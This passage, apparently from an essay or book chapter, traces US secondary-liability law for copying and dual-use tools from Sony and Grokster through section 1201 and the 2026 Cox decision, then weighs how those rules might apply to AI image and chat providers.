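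Sony won by five votes to four. The Copyright Act didn't mention liability for other people's infringement, so the majority borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company that knowingly sells a part made especially for infringing a patent can be liable for what its customers do with it, but not for the sale alone of a "staple article", an ordinary product with other uses. The majority held that selling copying equipment is lawful if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later met that standard, because some copyright owners allowed it and the majority considered it fair use even without permission.

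The majority was also concerned about others who benefited from the machine. The two studios owned well below 10% of television programming, but a ruling in their favour would have given them effective control over a device that people also used to record the rest. Representatives of the main professional sports leagues testified that they didn't mind home taping. Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's programme, said that recording it was a real service to families.

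### File sharing

Two decades later, film studios, record companies and songwriters sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away software for swapping files directly between users' computers. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, according to the text of *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A statistician hired by the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast admitted that most downloads were infringing, but they ran no central server and couldn't see who was copying what.

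An appeals court had decided for the companies, reasoning that a supplier of a product with substantial lawful uses could be liable only if it knew of specific infringements and failed to act. On that view, makers could avoid liability by designing their software so that they would not learn of infringements. The Supreme Court unanimously set the decision aside and held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. That object must be evident from what the distributor says or does to encourage infringement.

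Justice David Souter's opinion emphasised three kinds of evidence that the companies had this object:

- **The customers they wanted.** Both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had found to be facilitating mass infringement. StreamCast promoted itself as the best alternative to Napster, while Grokster arranged for people who searched the web for "Napster" to find its own site.
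- **The absence of filters.** Neither company tried to develop tools to reduce infringement. StreamCast even blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it thought were monitoring its network.
- **The source of their income.** The companies sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

Souter said that neither a failure to filter nor a business model that profits from heavy use would be enough alone. The efforts to win over Napster's users were much stronger evidence. StreamCast's draft advertisements counted, even though it may never have published them, because they showed what the company wanted. Its chief technology officer had also written that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued".

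Few suppliers are so frank, which is a weakness of relying on this kind of evidence. A competitor with the same software, users and income might have escaped liability if its executives' emails had revealed less about their intent. *Grokster* therefore allows courts to treat identical programs differently, much as double effect distinguishes between the two labs that publish the same detector for opposite reasons. This is less strange in a lawsuit than in a ban on a technology, because the court is judging what a particular distributor did. But suppliers can also reduce their legal risk by being more discreet, without reducing the harm their customers do.

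### Why the share of unlawful use didn't decide either case

The copyright owners in *Grokster* asked the Court to rule that a product used "principally" for infringement doesn't qualify for the protection that Sony received. This would have been a principal-purpose test that defined purpose by actual use. The Court declined to specify how much infringing use would disqualify a product under the *Sony* rule, since it could decide the case on evidence of the companies' intent.

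The Court hadn't needed a number in 1984 either. The test was whether the Betamax was *capable* of substantial lawful uses, so the majority could consider possible future uses as well as current ones. The trial judge had reasoned similarly that, whatever percentage of future recording turned out to be illegal, it would be extremely harsh to deprive the public of a machine with some lawful use.

Six of the justices in *Grokster* discussed how much of the file sharing was lawful, and they split evenly. The copyright owners' expert had classed 75% of the files as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that the remaining 10% was close to the share of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had clearly authorised, which was about 9%. He also expected lawful file sharing to grow. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that nobody had established what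 was in that 10%, and that the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. She added that even a large number of lawful copies might not count as substantial if infringing copies vastly outnumbered them.

Ginsburg's approach would make it harder for a supplier to defend a harmful product by pointing to a few innocent users. But a percentage is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If people make a billion pictures with an image editor and 1% are unlawful, the editor produces ten million unlawful pictures. A small app that makes 1,000 pictures, 90% of them unlawful, produces 900. A new product also has no record of use when its maker decides whether to release it, and the percentage can change later even if the product does not.

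### Copy protection: three ways to prove a purpose

Congress has written a more detailed purpose test for tools that break copy protection, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which dates from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids people to make or supply a tool if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Somebody designed or produced it *primarily* for getting round copy protection.
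2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that.
3. Its supplier markets it for that use, or knowingly has someone else do so.

A court can use different evidence to assess each condition. It can read the code and the engineers' messages to assess the design, look at sales and what customers do to assess other commercial uses, and read the advertisements to assess the marketing. The supplier can't avoid liability by arranging only one kind of evidence in its favour. For example, a company that calls its DVD-copying program a "backup assistant" may pass the marketing test but still fail the design test.

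Google's 2018 clause would have been easier to apply if it had divided "principal purpose" in this way. The analysts who used Maven's software to watch roads and choose targets would still have been a hard case, but reviewers would at least have known to examine the design documents, the pattern of use and the Pentagon's announcements, and that a bad finding on any one of these was enough for the clause to apply.

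Section 1201 expressly covers parts of a product as well as the whole, so a company can't make a tool for breaking copy protection lawful by building it into a media player with many innocent features. Under a test based only on the whole product's principal purpose, adding other uses could change the result. Section 1201 closes that gap, which became clear when Maven later spread into logistics and budgeting.

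These conditions are stricter than the *Sony* rule, under which a substantial lawful use protects the seller unless other evidence shows the seller's intent. A tool with such a use could still be illegal under section 1201 if its maker designed it mainly to break encryption. But the section doesn't restrict a general-purpose tool just because misuse is foreseeable. If a law applied the same three conditions to tools for attacking civilians, it would not ban a rescue company's aerial detector, even if the company knew that a few of its customers were armed groups.

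### Knowing without intending

Three Supreme Court decisions since 2023 have dealt with suppliers that knew about wrongdoing and didn't stop it. All three suppliers won.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs argued that social media companies had helped the terrorist group ISIS carry out an attack. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, recommended its posts through their algorithms, and did too little to remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, summarising the decision in her separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), explains that a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it consciously and culpably participates in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies did not meet this test, because they gave ISIS no special treatment and the connection between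 their services and the attack was too remote.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that American dealers sold illegally to traffickers, who supplied Mexican drug cartels. US law generally protects gun makers from lawsuits over the misuse of their products. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes an exception for a manufacturer that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing firearms and so causes the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done so by aiding and abetting the dealers.

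The Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim in June 2025. It had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers helped with. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

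Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, knew much more. Over about two years, a company working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to share music illegally. Cox warned subscribers and sometimes suspended them, and claimed this ended 98% of the infringement identified. The copyright owners replied that Cox had permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the owners $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

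On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided unanimously that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it *intended* people to use its service for infringement. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use, which is the *Sony* test.

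### What remains of liability for knowing supply

Before *Cox*, lower courts had often held companies liable if they knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Law professor Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected that standard. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She gave the example of a customer who asks for a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sign him up without risking liability.

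Sotomayor would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If you give someone a gun knowing for certain that they will shoot somebody, the law can treat you as intending to help, even if you would prefer that nobody got shot. But the knowledge has to be fairly specific. Cox knew which connection somebody had used but not who had used it, and one connection might serve a family, a neighbour with the password, or a university residence.

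*Cox* interprets copyright law, and Thomas based it partly on Congress's silence about secondary liability in the Copyright Act. It doesn't abolish liability for aiding and abetting in other areas of law. Within copyright, it also leaves in place the separate doctrine of vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of a venue owner, who can be liable when musicians perform songs there without permission, even without knowing about the particular songs. The appeals court had found that Cox wasn't vicariously liable because it charged subscribers a flat monthly fee whatever they did.

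The differences between these rules are easier to see if we apply each one to the three detector suppliers from the discussion of complicity, with attacks on villagers in place of infringement.

| Supplier | *Cox* rule | Aiding and abetting | Section 1201's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes openly | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not covered |
| Sells to a known abuser | Not liable | Possibly liable | Not covered |
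| Customises for the abuse | Probably liable | Probably liable | Probably covered |

All three rules cover a supplier that tunes its detector on particular villages at the armed group's request. Only aiding and abetting might cover a company that sells the group an ordinary detector, and a court would probably want evidence that the company knew another massacre was almost certain. That company is complicit under Lepora and Goodin's account, so a law modelled on *Cox* would leave out one of the most serious ways a supplier can share responsibility for a customer's wrong.

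### Applying the rules to AI companies

Disney and Universal, which had earlier sued over the Betamax, sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. They alleged that Midjourney infringed their copyrights and was also responsible for infringement by its users, who could ask for pictures of famous characters. They argued that the company could block such pictures because it already had measures to block violence and nudity.

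Two months earlier, a federal judge in New York had let newspapers continue with a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The judge thought it plausible that the companies knew, or had reason to know, about the infringement. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of knowledge standard a year later in *Cox*.

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to win cases against AI companies over what their users generate. Mann, a law professor who writes for SCOTUSblog, also expects companies to cite the decision in disputes over errant AI. An AI company would argue that it never encouraged anyone to infringe and that its assistant has many lawful uses, the defence that worked for Cox.

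But Sony had no contact with buyers of its video recorders after the sale, whereas the provider of a hosted AI service receives every request, produces every answer on its own computers, and can refuse a request or close an account. Cox could close accounts too, but the Court noted that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their connections and can't directly control that use. An AI provider can often read a request for an infringing picture before generating the picture.

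The image generator also supplies more than a recorder does. In *Sony*, the Court distinguished a 1911 case in which a film company was liable for selling an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur* that others then showed to the public. The film company supplied the work itself, while Sony supplied only a machine for copying what the studios broadcast. If someone types a character's name and gets a recognisable picture of the character, the provider looks more like the film company. A court might then treat the provider as a direct infringer, in which case the limits in *Cox* on liability for what other people do wouldn't protect it.

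These differences may matter less under *Cox* than one would expect. Thomas mentioned internet providers' limited knowledge and control as background, but the rule he stated doesn't depend on them. Read literally, it would protect an AI company that watched a user repeatedly make infringing pictures and did nothing, as long as the company hadn't encouraged the user, its service had substantial lawful uses and it wasn't making the copies itself.

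A company's ability to see and block requests matters more to three other arguments for liability. Under *Grokster*, a company's failure to use filters can support other evidence that it wanted people to infringe. Vicarious liability requires both the ability to supervise users and a direct profit from infringement. A company that charges a flat subscription could argue, as Cox did, that it doesn't profit directly, but this would be harder to argue for a company that charges for each picture. Under Sotomayor's approach, detailed records could give a company the knowledge that Cox lacked, because they might show exactly what was requested and from which account.

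The Betamax comparison works better for a model that anyone can download, since its publisher usually has no contact with users afterwards. It also works fairly well for a company that sells access to other businesses and never learns who their customers are. Even a provider that sees every request may not learn enough to recognize misuse, because a rescue team and a militia could send the same requests to a model that detects objects in aerial images.

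### Liability is narrower than wrongdoing

The justices were deciding who should pay, and they had reasons for caution that don't apply when we ask who acted badly. A wilful infringer can owe up to $150,000 for each work, so a mistaken ruling could bankrupt a company that did little wrong. Breyer worried in *Grokster* that if courts weighed good and bad uses case by case, inventors in garages and dorm rooms would have to guess the outcome and might give up. For that reason, a clear rule may be worth having even if it lets some careless suppliers escape liability.

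Judges also hesitate to make policy that legislators have avoided. In *Smith & Wesson*, Jackson wrote separately that Mexico was faulting the whole firearms industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit", as Howe reports for SCOTUSblog. That is a reason for a court to dismiss the lawsuit, but a manufacturer may still have a moral duty to find out which dealers are supplying the cartels, and it could do more to find out than the law requires.

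Lawmakers can still impose a stricter duty on a supplier that wins in court. The EU's ban on undressing tools requires providers to have safeguards if they could foresee the images, even if they never intended anyone to make them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could amend the Copyright Act to define how much knowledge makes a supplier liable, what counts as a material contribution, and what evidence is enough to prove intent.
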